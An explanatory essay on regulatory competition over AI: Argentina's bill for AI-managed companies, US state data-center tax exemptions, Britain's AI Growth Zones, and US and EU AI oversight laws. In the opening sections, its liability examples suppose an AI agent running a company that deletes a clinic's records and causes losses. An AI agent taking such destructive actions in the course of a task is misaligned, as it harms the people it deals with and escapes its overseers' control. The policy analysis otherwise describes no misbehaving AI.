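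Milei compares the first two rows, where the clinic is better off with the automated company. But people who run software anonymously to avoid the courts have little reason to register and name themselves. Most founders of automated companies would probably come from the last two rows, which cover people who already run businesses under their own names or through ordinary companies. If they replaced human directors with AI agents, their victims would be worse off.

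The word "Automated" in a company's name would help people who can choose whether to deal with it. A clinic, for example, might ask for a deposit or check the company's insurance before signing a contract. Someone hit by the company's delivery robot would have had no chance to take such precautions.

Pessarini reports in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, an article for the news agency EFE, that if the harm was intentional, Argentina's draft would let victims reach the owners' personal wealth as well as the company's assets, and prosecutors could charge the owners. Pablo Serdán, a lawyer she interviewed, asks how anyone would prove intent when an algorithm made the decision. Delaware's draft for AI-managed companies would have courts presume that an agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions, and it would require a minimum amount of capital.

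### The safeguards in Kargieman's proposal

The bill draws on an academic paper by Emiliano Kargieman, the Argentine chief executive of the satellite company Satellogic. Pessarini writes that Kargieman's proposal included supervisory bodies, insurance, an off switch for the system, and a committee of people jointly liable for the company's debts. Maximiliano Firtman, an AI expert, told her that the bill specifies none of these.

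Insurance would pay the clinic's remaining $400,000 if the policy covered that much. It would also discourage recklessness, because an insurer would charge more for an untested agent. Joint liability would normally let the clinic collect the whole debt from any one committee member, so each member would have a strong reason to stop a dangerous agent early. The switch could stop an agent from deleting a second clinic's records, but it would not pay for the first clinic's loss.

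These safeguards make it harder for a government to attract registrations, because insurance is expensive and few people would agree to sit on a committee if they could lose their homes as a result. Even so, Kargieman told senators that autonomous companies need more regulation than traditional ones, according to a letter from more than 30 civil society organizations described in Infobae's *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas* (2026). The organizations also say the government rejected all seventeen minimum conditions that the Senate committee heard at its first meeting, on June 24.

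### Super RIGI and the data centers

A company registered in Buenos Aires could run on servers in Virginia, so the companies bill alone would bring Argentina few buildings or jobs. Milei's government has a separate package, Super RIGI, to attract large AI data centers. Pessarini describes a regime before Congress that would give tax benefits to large investments in technology industries.

Super RIGI takes its name from RIGI, an incentive regime for large investments that Congress approved in 2024. Projects of at least $200 million pay income tax at 25 percent, while large Argentine companies ordinarily pay up to 35 percent. A data center with annual taxable profit of $100 million would pay $25 million instead of $35 million. RIGI also guarantees the main tax, customs and currency rules for 30 years, so a later government could not raise the data center's rate during that period.

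The guarantee matters because Argentina has a history of sudden policy changes, and investors in a data center face much the same risk as those in the pipeline example. But a 30-year concession is hard to undo, even if every competing country later agrees to stop offering such terms.

Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams* (2026) reports that Argentina had 29 data centers in mid-2026, compared with 5,427 in the United States. OpenAI and an Argentine partner have announced a $25 billion project in Patagonia, where the cold would reduce the need for air conditioning. According to the article, such plans are unlikely to all be carried out, because the power grid barely meets existing demand and the region is dry. Tax benefits alone would not solve either problem.

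### Changes in the Senate

Senators objected most to the lack of a responsible human. In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced a change. She said the body that manages an automated company should include at least one legal person competent to control automated systems, according to La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado*. El Cronista reported that the new wording would require identifiable humans and that Sturzenegger had agreed to it.

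The difference between these two accounts matters to the clinic because a legal person can be another company. If an automated company could appoint a management company with $10,000 in the bank, the clinic could recover at most $10,000, unless it could also sue the people behind the management company. A named human who was personally liable would have much more to lose.

In September, the civil society organizations decided that rewording the bill would not be enough. C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas* reported that Bullrich's amendments had still not appeared. The organizations asked the Senate to remove both new forms of company and to require human authorization before AI takes any significant corporate action. The Argentine Industrial Union, which represents manufacturers, also wanted both forms removed. Businesses sometimes oppose lighter rules, especially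 when those rules might help new competitors.

The bill was still in committee in late September. The Senate held two long sessions in the second half of November, but neither Diario Panorama's *El Senado aprobó el tratado de patentes* nor Infobae's *Además de las leyes de Ludopatía I y II, el Senado aprobó* (2026) lists a vote on the bill. At the first session, senators gave final approval to a law restoring the limits on foreign ownership of rural land that Milei had removed by decree in 2023. His government wants to deregulate, but it has to bargain with allies who want less deregulation.

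An alternative bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, would also modernize company law and offer a fast, digital and predictable jurisdiction, but it would keep identifiable people responsible. Its sponsors apparently believe Argentina can compete for companies without giving up that protection.

### Whether other governments follow

Milei regards most AI regulation as a mistake, so he would probably want to avoid it even if no company could move abroad. If Argentina passes his bill, its government will get roughly the rules it wanted, so Argentina's own loosening would be weak evidence of a race to the bottom.

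The bill could still start a race to the bottom elsewhere. As in the first two-state example, one government that deregulates out of conviction can push others to follow reluctantly if enough companies are willing to move. Argentina has few AI firms of its own, so despite its size it has the same incentive as a small state to undercut other countries' regulations.

There is little sign so far that other governments are following Argentina. Delaware's legislature ordered work on AI companies in June 2025, almost a year before Milei's bill, so Argentina cannot have prompted it. Sturzenegger called his proposal an "experiment" and acknowledged that Argentine company law had no precedent for it. The Next Web reports that most governments are tightening their rules on AI.

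The clearest evidence of a race would be a government dropping its requirement for human managers and citing the companies it had lost to Argentina. Other countries could also make Argentine registration less attractive. If Brazil required every company selling there to name a person liable for its debts, an automated Argentine company would have to find one or give up its Brazilian customers.

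## Data centers: what governments give up to host AI capital

Data centers are the part of an AI business that cannot easily move, so governments that want to tax AI capital compete to host them. American states have competed mainly by offering them sales tax exemptions.

### What decides where a data center goes

Companies choosing a site for a data center look first for electricity. A large data center uses 100 megawatts or more, as much as ten Virginia towns of 10,000 people each, according to *Data Centers in Virginia*, a December 2024 review by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which does research for Virginia's legislature. A modern campus also needs a large, flat site near a high-voltage line. Rural Mecklenburg County won a Microsoft data center mainly because it had a suitable site ready when the company was looking.

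Some data centers have to be near their users because data takes time to travel. A bank's payment system, for example, has to be close to its customers, but a company can train an AI model hundreds of miles from anyone who will use it. More places can therefore compete for AI data centers than for ordinary ones.

Companies told JLARC that they also consider local workers, regulation and permits, and that they regularly rank sales tax exemptions among the top factors. But Northern Virginia, which has 13 percent of the world's data center capacity, became a hub before it offered any exemption. Early data companies went there to be near federal agencies, and others followed after an internet exchange point opened in the 1990s.

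### Bargaining before and after construction

Suppose a data center's building and power connection cost $100 million and its servers cost $200 million. Over the five years the servers last, it would earn $400 million before tax in State A, or $390 million after tax in State B. After those costs, the company would make $100 million before tax in A or $90 million after tax in B, so A can charge at most $10 million in tax without losing the project. Once the company has built in A, moving to B would mean paying another $100 million for a building and power connection. A can then charge up to $110 million before moving becomes more profitable for the company.

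The economist Raymond Vernon called this reversal the "obsolescing bargain" in 1971, with mines and oil wells in mind. Companies anticipate it, so they ask for long guarantees before they build. Texas exempts a qualifying data center from sales tax for 15 or 20 years. Argentina's incentive regime fixes the main tax rules for 30 years, and Super RIGI would extend that regime to AI.

The company can bargain again when its servers wear out. Equipment makes up about two-thirds of what data centers invest in Virginia, and companies replace most of the computers about every five years. A's limit is still $110 million if the company has no other building, but it drops back to $10 million if the company already has room for the new servers in a building in B. Large cloud companies own campuses in many states, so they keep more bargaining power than a mine owner does.

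Washington State used its stronger position in April 2026. A new law ended existing data centers' tax exemption on replacement servers but let new data centers keep theirs, according to TechRadar's *Tax breaks for AI infrastructure face growing scrutiny across states*. A government that does this too often may deter new projects. When Virginia's legislators debated ending the state's exemption, Governor Abigail Spanberger's office was wary of "going back on Virginia's commitments", according to Associated Press' *Virginia has a data center boon* (2026).

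### Exemptions that outgrew their forecasts

In 2008 Virginia became the seventh state to exempt data centers from sales tax. By 2024, JLARC, Virginia's legislative auditor, counted 34 states with exemptions, including every state that borders Virginia. Some states also made their exemptions easier to get. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a University of Georgia study for the state auditor, reports that Tennessee cut its minimum investment from $250 million to about $100 million. In its smallest counties, Georgia cut the requirement from $100 million and 20 jobs to $25 million and 5 jobs, though it raised the job requirement in its larger counties from 20 to 25.

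Legislators badly underestimated the cost. The table combines figures from Justice and Shepherd for Georgia, Bloomberg Government for Illinois, National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption* for Texas and The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia’s Data Center Tax Debate* (2026) for Virginia.

| State | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $56.6 million, forecast in 2016 for fiscal 2021 | $1.9 billion in fiscal 2025 |
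| Texas | $14.6 million, forecast for the 2014–15 budget | $3.3 billion, forecast for the 2028–29 budget |
| Georgia | $10.3 million in 2020 | $474.2 million in 2025 |
| Illinois | $10 million at the start | $370 million after four years |

These exemptions generally have no ceiling, so their cost rises with the amount companies spend on servers. In Virginia that spending grew from $21.7 billion to $33.2 billion in one year.

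Ten states each gave up more than $100 million a year to data center tax breaks, about $3.1 billion in all, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually* (2025). The figures come from Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies and wants these tax breaks ended. The true total is probably higher, because at least 14 states failed to disclose their losses, according to a later report by the group. Illinois stopped publishing an annual figure in fiscal 2023 (Fortune, 2026).

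The National Taxpayers Union, which favors lower taxes, objects to calling this revenue a loss. It argues that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, for good reason, and that data centers get the same treatment. Companies do tend to pass a tax on their equipment to customers through higher prices, and customers may then pay sales tax on top of it. But Virginia generally reserves its exemption for data centers that invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs, so smaller data centers pay tax on the same servers. A state that only wanted to avoid taxing equipment would have no reason to set those minimums.

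### What Virginia pays and what it gets

In fiscal 2025, 56 data center operators in Virginia saved $1.94 billion in sales tax and employed 9,395 people, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). Virginia and its localities gave up about $207,000 for each permanent job. The average salary in the newly created jobs was nearly $120,000. Operators added 1,610 jobs during the year, or one for about every $1.2 million of waived tax. Including the 22,107 jobs that the state estimates data centers support at other businesses lowers the cost to about $62,000 per job. The operators reported their own figures, and the state did not check them.

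The exemption looks better by other measures. Cardinal News (2026) reports that it produced $6.10 in labor income for each dollar of tax waived, while no other Virginia incentive produced more than $2.10. It also produced more jobs per million dollars than any other kind of incentive except grants. However, JLARC attributes 59,000 of the industry's 74,000 jobs to construction, and those last only while companies keep building. About 1,500 people may work on a data center at the busiest point of construction, but a typical 250,000-square-foot one needs only about 50 once it is built.

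Virginia's state government recovers 48 cents in revenue for each dollar it gives up to data centers, slightly more than the 41 cents it gets from its average incentive. Local governments do much better because they tax the buildings and computers every year. Data centers provided 31 percent of Loudoun County's revenue in fiscal 2023 and 7 percent of Prince William County's. Both counties have cut their real estate tax rates, and Mecklenburg County built new schools.

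Counties also compete, and some in Virginia have cut their tax rates to attract data centers. As a result, one Virginia county would collect $10.8 million over five years on $150 million of computer equipment, while another would collect only $0.4 million.

Higher household electricity bills are harder to attribute to data centers. A study for JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit commission, found that data centers were paying the full cost of serving them in 2024. But demand for power in Virginia could double within ten years, mostly because of data centers, and utilities would have to build power plants and lines that every customer helps pay for. JLARC estimates that this could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation. If the expected data centers never arrived, or several large ones closed, the remaining customers could be left paying for unneeded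 plants and lines. Households in Richmond would share these costs without receiving any of the tax revenue that Loudoun County collects from data centers.

### Whether tax breaks change where companies build

A tax break attracts investment only if the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies of American business incentives. He concluded that a typical incentive changes the decisions of 2 to 25 percent of the companies that receive it, and that many studies overstate the effect.

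Data centers could respond to tax exemptions more strongly than most businesses do. The exemption saves about $9 million to $15.5 million on a facility that costs $250 million to $325 million, and the company saves again each time it buys a new set of servers. In 2019 JLARC estimated that 90 percent of the investment by companies using Virginia's exemption would not have come without it. Georgia used that figure in its own 2022 evaluation. Using data on centers in all 50 states, Justice and Shepherd estimated that Georgia's exemption accounted for only 30 percent of data center construction there.

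Virginia gains money if the exemption attracted 90 percent of the investment but loses money if it attracted 30 percent. The state expects investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 to bring in $5.35 billion in state and local taxes over five years, or $2.11 billion after subtracting the $3.23 billion of waived sales tax. Without the exemption, it would have less investment to tax but would collect sales tax on what remained. The table applies the state's method to different estimates of how much investment the exemption attracted.

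| Investment due to the exemption | Revenue with it ($ million) | Revenue without it ($ million) | Gain or loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (JLARC) | 2,112 | 858 | +1,254 |
| 75% | 2,112 | 2,145 | −33 |
| 30% (Justice and Shepherd, for Georgia) | 2,112 | 6,006 | −3,894 |
| 25% (top of Bartik's range) | 2,112 | 6,435 | −4,323 |

Virginia's exemption pays for itself only if it attracted at least three-quarters of the investment. That seems unlikely given the state's other advantages, though Georgia's figure comes from a single model and may not fit Virginia.

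Both states have reasons besides revenue to keep their exemptions. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) estimates that Georgia's exemption added about $1.26 billion to the state's economy in fiscal 2025, compared with $474.2 million in waived tax. The state recovered only about $41.5 million of that tax.

Even the 30 percent depends on what other states do. Justice and Shepherd allow for competing exemptions nearby in their model, and note that an exemption may attract less investment as more states offer one. If Georgia alone ended its exemption, some projects would go to its neighbors, but few would move if every state ended its exemption together, as in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model.

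### States pull back

States have begun to withdraw these concessions without waiting for one another. Minnesota ended its sales tax exemption on data centers' electricity in July 2025. Corbley's *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them* (2026) reports that in 2026 Ohio's governor stopped granting new exemptions and Pennsylvania's legislature passed a repeal in late June. Robinson reports in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* that Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, has proposed ending the exemption for new data centers. Similar efforts stalled in Arizona, Georgia and Maryland.

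Virginia's Senate voted in early 2026 to end the exemption. The Data Center Coalition, which represents large technology companies, said this would "effectively halt investment". Senator Richard Stuart, a Republican, said it wouldn't slow the industry "one iota". The House wanted to keep the exemption, and the dispute delayed the state budget for months. The compromise kept the exemption but requires data centers to pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity for two years, up to $600 million a year in total. *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026) calls this the first statewide tax of its kind.

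Some local governments have temporarily stopped data center construction. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium on new data centers in August 2025 after residents objected to a secretive project near the city's wells.

Utility regulators have written special tariffs to protect other customers. Ohio's regulator approved one for data centers in July 2025, and Virginia's created a separate class for very large customers that November. From 2027, these customers in Virginia must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 percent of the grid capacity and 60 percent of the generating capacity they reserve. A data center that reserved 100 megawatts but used only 40 would still pay for 85 megawatts of grid capacity and 60 megawatts of generating capacity. These minimum payments reduce the risk that households will pay for unused equipment, but they do not stop scarce power from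 becoming more expensive for everyone.

Texas has gone furthest. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott paused grid-connection approvals and environmental permits for data centers until the state completes an audit due in December. Earlier in the year, the grid operator ERCOT said projects had requested connections for about 410 gigawatts, roughly 80 times what all of Virginia's data centers used in 2024. Many of these projects may never go ahead, since developers often apply in several places.

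On November 9, Texas legislators filed at least five bills to repeal the sales tax exemption. All would end it for new projects, but they differ over the 138 facilities that already have it. One House bill would honor existing exemptions until they expire. The main Senate bill, which 23 of the 31 senators and senators-elect signed on the first day, would end them at once. Doing so would use the bargaining power that Texas gained when companies finished building, but it might make future investors doubt the state's promises. State auditors have found that six of the 20 facilities they reviewed did not meet the exemption's conditions.

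These reversals suggest that some states no longer expect to lose much by acting alone. When power is scarce, a state that can offer a grid connection has less need to offer a tax break. Legislators can also now see the cost, and voters worry about their electricity bills.

### Britain's AI Growth Zones

Britain is still adding concessions, more through permits and power than through sales tax. In January 2025 the government announced AI Growth Zones, areas where data centers would get faster planning decisions and help with grid connections. It chose Culham, in Oxfordshire, as the first. In November it promised data centers in some zones cheaper electricity from April 2027, with discounts of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland. A data center that steadily used 100 megawatts would save about £21 million a year with the full £24 discount.

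The zones resemble export-processing zones because the government offers special terms in only part of the country. The discount may partly pay for itself, since Scotland often has more wind power than the grid can carry south. Faster planning decisions could harm residents more if they leave less time to study noise and water use or to raise objections. Priority on the grid can also delay connections for other customers, such as housing developers.

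### Which protections gave way

American states have competed mostly through sales tax breaks, which the global minimum tax does not restrain. They have had little reason to offer weaker labor laws. At JLARC's average pay figure of $100,000, a data center with 50 workers has a payroll of about $5 million, so even a 10 percent cut in labor costs would save only $500,000 a year. To qualify for Virginia's sales tax exemption, a data center must create jobs that pay at least 150 percent of the local average wage. The state also still limits when data centers may run their diesel generators.

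Protections for neighbors have been weaker. A third of Virginia's data centers are near homes, in some cases because local officials granted exceptions to land-use rules. Noise ordinances written for parties and barking dogs rarely cover a data center's constant low hum, and the maximum civil penalty is typically $500. Those ordinances were already weak when the industry arrived, much as Mexico's lead standard was when American batteries arrived. The land-use exceptions are closer to a race to the bottom, because officials relaxed a rule for a particular investor.

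Competition has also made public oversight harder. Some officials sign nondisclosure agreements with developers, so residents may not learn who wants to build until after officials have made the main decisions. Ferguson's proposal would ban such agreements in Washington State and require data centers to disclose their water and energy use.

The largest effect on people may come through state budgets. Virginia's Senate had planned to end the data center tax exemption and spend the revenue on public employees' pay, health care and childcare. The new electricity tax will raise at most $600 million a year, less than a third of what the exemption cost in fiscal 2025.

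## Laws on AI oversight: who loosened and who tightened

American states competed for data centers mainly by giving up tax revenue. They could also compete by imposing fewer requirements on AI companies, such as testing models, reporting accidents or checking hiring software for bias. Since 2024, governments have both loosened and tightened such requirements.

| Date | Government | Change | Direction |
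|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | California | Governor vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models | Looser |
| January 2025 | United States | President Trump revokes his predecessor's order on AI safety | Looser |
| August 2025 | Colorado | Delays its 2024 law on AI and discrimination until June 2026 | Looser |
| September 2025 | California | SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Tighter |
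| December 2025 | New York | Governor signs the RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect in January 2027 | Tighter |
| Early 2026 | Utah | A safety bill for large developers dies in the state Senate | Looser |
| May 2026 | Colorado | Replaces its 2024 law with a narrower one | Looser |
| May 2026 | Connecticut | Legislature passes SB 5, on AI in employment, consumer services and products for young people | Tighter |
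| July 2026 | European Union | Postpones duties on high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | Looser |
| August 2026 | European Union | Gains the power to fine developers of general-purpose models | Tighter |
| 2026 | Illinois | SB 315 requires annual audits | Tighter |
| 2026 | California | Adds laws on AI auditing | Tighter |

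The reasons for each change matter more than a count of the rows, which would prove little because the changes aren't equivalent. Vetoing a bill leaves existing protections in place, and a law on biased hiring software guards against different harms than a law on dangerous models. A government might loosen a rule because it fears losing companies, wants to stay ahead of China, thinks compliance costs too much, or finds the rule badly written. Only the first reason is evidence that it is competing for firms.

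### The reasons for loosening

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to shut their models down (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The attorney general could have held them liable for harm. OpenAI warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs to "leave the state in search of greater opportunity elsewhere" (West Hawaii Today, *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill*, 2024). Google and Meta also opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

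Governor Newsom gave other reasons for his veto, saying the bill could create a false sense of security because it covered only large and expensive models. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings or for important decisions, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). CALÓ News quotes his concern about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". Newsom begins his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he clearly had the industry's location in mind, but he did not say that any of them would move.

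Colorado's 2024 law covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a school place or medical care. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and businesses using the systems had to assess their effects every year. When Governor Jared Polis signed the law, he said he worried about its effect on the technology industry and would prefer a national rule. On April 9, 2026, Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Polis signed a replacement on May 14, before any court had ruled. The new law relies on notices to the public, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says it drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

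Utah's bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. Then a White House office wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Senate did not pass it. In both Utah and Colorado, the visible pressure came from the federal government rather than a rival state.

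The European Union has come closer to officially expressing a fear of losing companies. In a 2024 report for the European Commission, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi warned that nearly 30 percent of the most valuable start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. He blamed restrictive rules and a shortage of investors. All of those moves came before the EU's AI Act, which passed in 2024. When the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk duties, it argued mainly that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The proposal was part of an "Omnibus" package meant to cut the cost of complying with digital rules and make European companies more competitive. Keeping companies in Europe was therefore probably one of several motives for the delay.

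Nobody in charge of California's veto or Colorado's rewrite argued publicly that it was needed to keep business from leaving. Their silence is imperfect evidence of their motives, since few officials would admit to weakening a protection because a company threatened to leave. But some officials elsewhere have openly cited the risk of losing business. European governments said they created second shipping registers to keep shipowners, and Delaware's Secretary of State argues that AI-run business will go offshore unless the state provides a legal form for it.

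### States that copied a stricter neighbor

So far, the clearest cases of states imitating one another have tightened oversight, whereas in a race to the bottom they should imitate loosening more readily. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after his veto, arguing that the state could protect people without stopping the industry's growth. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, presented the RAISE Act as building on California's law while the federal government failed to act. Illinois then required annual audits, which SB 53 does not.

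States also appear to have held back. SB 53 relies on disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and broader liability for harm. Hochul had New York's legislators bring the RAISE Act closer to California's text, and the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Fear of losing developers could explain these changes, but so could a wish to spare developers two sets of paperwork, or expert advice. Newsom, for example, took advice from a group that included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li after he vetoed SB 1047.

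States have also acted against the industry's wishes. Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Texas competes hard for charters, yet it passed an AI law with support from both parties. The law requires government agencies and health care providers to disclose their use of AI and bans developing systems that encourage suicide or crime, according to Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). These laws do not look like a race to the bottom, though a handful of laws over two years is weaker evidence of a pattern than decades of data on mine inspections.

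### How companies and regulators respond to each other

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as two connected games. In the "local" game, which takes place in one country, the government first decides whether to regulate. The company then complies or evades the rule. If it evades, the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and the company can then leave the market.

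Suppose a company earns $30 million a year in a country before the cost of following a new rule, which is $10 million a year. If evading the rule would bring an average of $15 million a year in fines, the company complies. If the government has few inspectors and fines would average only $2 million a year, the company evades. If following the rule would cost $40 million a year and evading it $50 million, the company leaves, because both exceed what it earns there. In the fourth outcome of the local game, the government never regulates.

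In the "global" game, governments also compete to attract AI investment, and companies use the differences between countries to shape or avoid rules. It too has four possible outcomes:

- Many countries keep their own rules and accept some evasion.
- Governments agree on common rules because conflicting ones cost too much.
- One large market's strict rule spreads because companies don't want to build several versions, as when Apple adopted the EU's charging port worldwide.
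- Countries insist on separate systems, and companies have to build different products or abandon some markets.

Lancieri and his coauthors expect governments to set mostly separate rules on matters such as computing power and training data. They think groups of allied countries may still agree on some common rules where they benefit. They doubt that the EU's rules will spread, since Meta and Apple have already delayed AI products in Europe. They most fear that rules will converge because companies persuade every government to adopt permissive ones.

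A company can escape a rule without moving if its host government enforces the rule weakly. Lancieri and his coauthors say technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator. Many of these companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator took the lead in cases that affected people across the EU. For general-purpose AI models, the AI Act puts the European Commission in charge of enforcement and lets it fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A member state therefore cannot attract those developers by promising weak enforcement, although national authorities still enforce many of the rules on high-risk systems.

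The model does not include probabilities for its outcomes, so events can hardly prove it wrong. It also treats each government mostly as a single player. Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that technology companies in both the United States and China gain influence by using differences between local jurisdictions to discipline regulators. The industry's campaign against American state laws fits that argument, though the companies have mostly asked the federal government to override strict states instead of threatening to move to lenient ones.

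### Rules that apply where a company sells

OpenAI warned that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of California. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, pointed out that it would have covered any developer doing business in the state, wherever its offices were. A company could not have escaped the law by moving its engineers to Texas.

Suppose a developer sells $300 million of AI services a year in California, and a safety rule costs it $5 million. If the rule applies only to models trained in the state, the developer can train its next model in Nevada for an extra $1 million and save $4 million. If the rule applies to models sold in the state, moving the training saves nothing, and the developer must pay the $5 million or give up the $300 million in sales. This is the California effect, which depends on a market large enough that companies won't abandon it. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers,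 warned in December 2026 that some services, especially those of smaller businesses, may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a way to enforce such rules even on foreign developers. A developer would have to register its most advanced models with a national government before offering them in that country, and disclose in confidence how it had trained and tested them and which risks it knew about. Businesses that bought a model or its services without checking the registration would face penalties, much as employers do if they hire someone without checking that the person may legally work. A hospital in Chicago would therefore have a reason to refuse an unregistered model from a developer in Buenos Aires.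 The government could also halt a dangerous model quickly by suspending its registration.

Hadfield's registry would require only that the government know about a model, not that the model be safe. A rule tied to sales also misses some risks, because a developer can use a powerful model inside its own laboratory without selling it, and anyone can download an open model without going through a commercial seller who could check it.

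The Constitution also limits how far American states may burden trade with other states. xAI complained that Colorado's law applied to any AI system affecting even one Colorado resident, regardless of where the developer built it. That reach makes such a rule hard to escape. Rules on local sales are not automatically invalid, however. In 2023 the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states.

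Minnesota bans AI that makes fake nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July 2026, and in September a federal judge refused to suspend the ban. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge ruled mainly on xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, so the decision did not settle whether the ban is constitutional. xAI has appealed.

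### Loosening rules to beat China

American officials who want lighter rules talk much more about China than about companies moving. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said 50 different state regimes would "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race". MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Representative Erin Houchin, who supports a national rule, warned that the country could regulate itself "into falling behind China". When Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, he said there would be only one winner, probably the United States or China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026).

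Each government in this rivalry wants better AI than the other has and is not competing to attract firms. OpenAI, for example, is unlikely to move to Beijing to avoid a reporting duty. But a company can use a government's desire for better AI to argue for looser rules, even if it never considers leaving.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief makes sense only if the lead a country gains lasts, rules slow companies down substantially, and faster progress makes the country safer overall.

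He disputes all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a lead won by cutting rules may soon disappear while the damage remains. He argues that well-designed rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. He also expects deregulation to spread the dangers that governments fear, from large-scale disinformation to biological weapons, and to make very advanced AI harder to control.

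Abiri finds a similar pattern in China, though he acknowledges the evidence is more circumstantial because Beijing makes its decisions in private. In 2023 China eased the rules that most slowed its companies by dropping a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy from its draft rules on generative AI. It kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict control of political content, which most helped the state.

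Abiri's argument has weak points. A gap in average test scores doesn't measure everything that matters, and even a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI speeds up its own development. As he notes, much of the research on whether regulation slows innovation concerns pollution rules, and its findings may not apply to rules that delay the release of a new model. A government can also accept his point about risk and still fear that its rival will not hold back.

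Abiri's argument implies that governments can keep their rules without a treaty, although his title suggests that they are trapped like the two states in the first example. If loosening the rules hurts a country whatever its rival does, the country should keep them. In that example's terms, a government would gain 10 by dropping a protection worth 20. Governments that loosen their rules would be making a mistake that better evidence could correct. But if a temporary lead is worth 30, each government has a reason to loosen even though both end up worse off, and only an agreement that each can verify would stop them. Abiri and his opponents therefore disagree largely about how much a lead is worth.

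AI companies do sometimes warn that developers will move abroad. According to Abiri, Anthropic told the White House in 2025 that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas", but it was referring to a shortage of electricity, not regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in May 2023 that his company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but said within days that it had no plans to leave.

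### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Congress could end competition among states by preempting, or overriding, their laws. If State A requires two safety audits a year, State B requires one and State C requires none, the effect on people's protection in each state depends on what replaces those laws.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Federal minimum of one audit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
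| Single national rule of one audit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ban on state rules, with no federal audit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A federal minimum of one audit stops any state from attracting developers by requiring none, although State A may still worry about losing developers to States B and C. A single national rule ends the competition but lowers protection in State A. A federal ban on state rules, with no federal rule to replace them, also ends the competition, but it leaves every state with the result that a race to the bottom would have produced.

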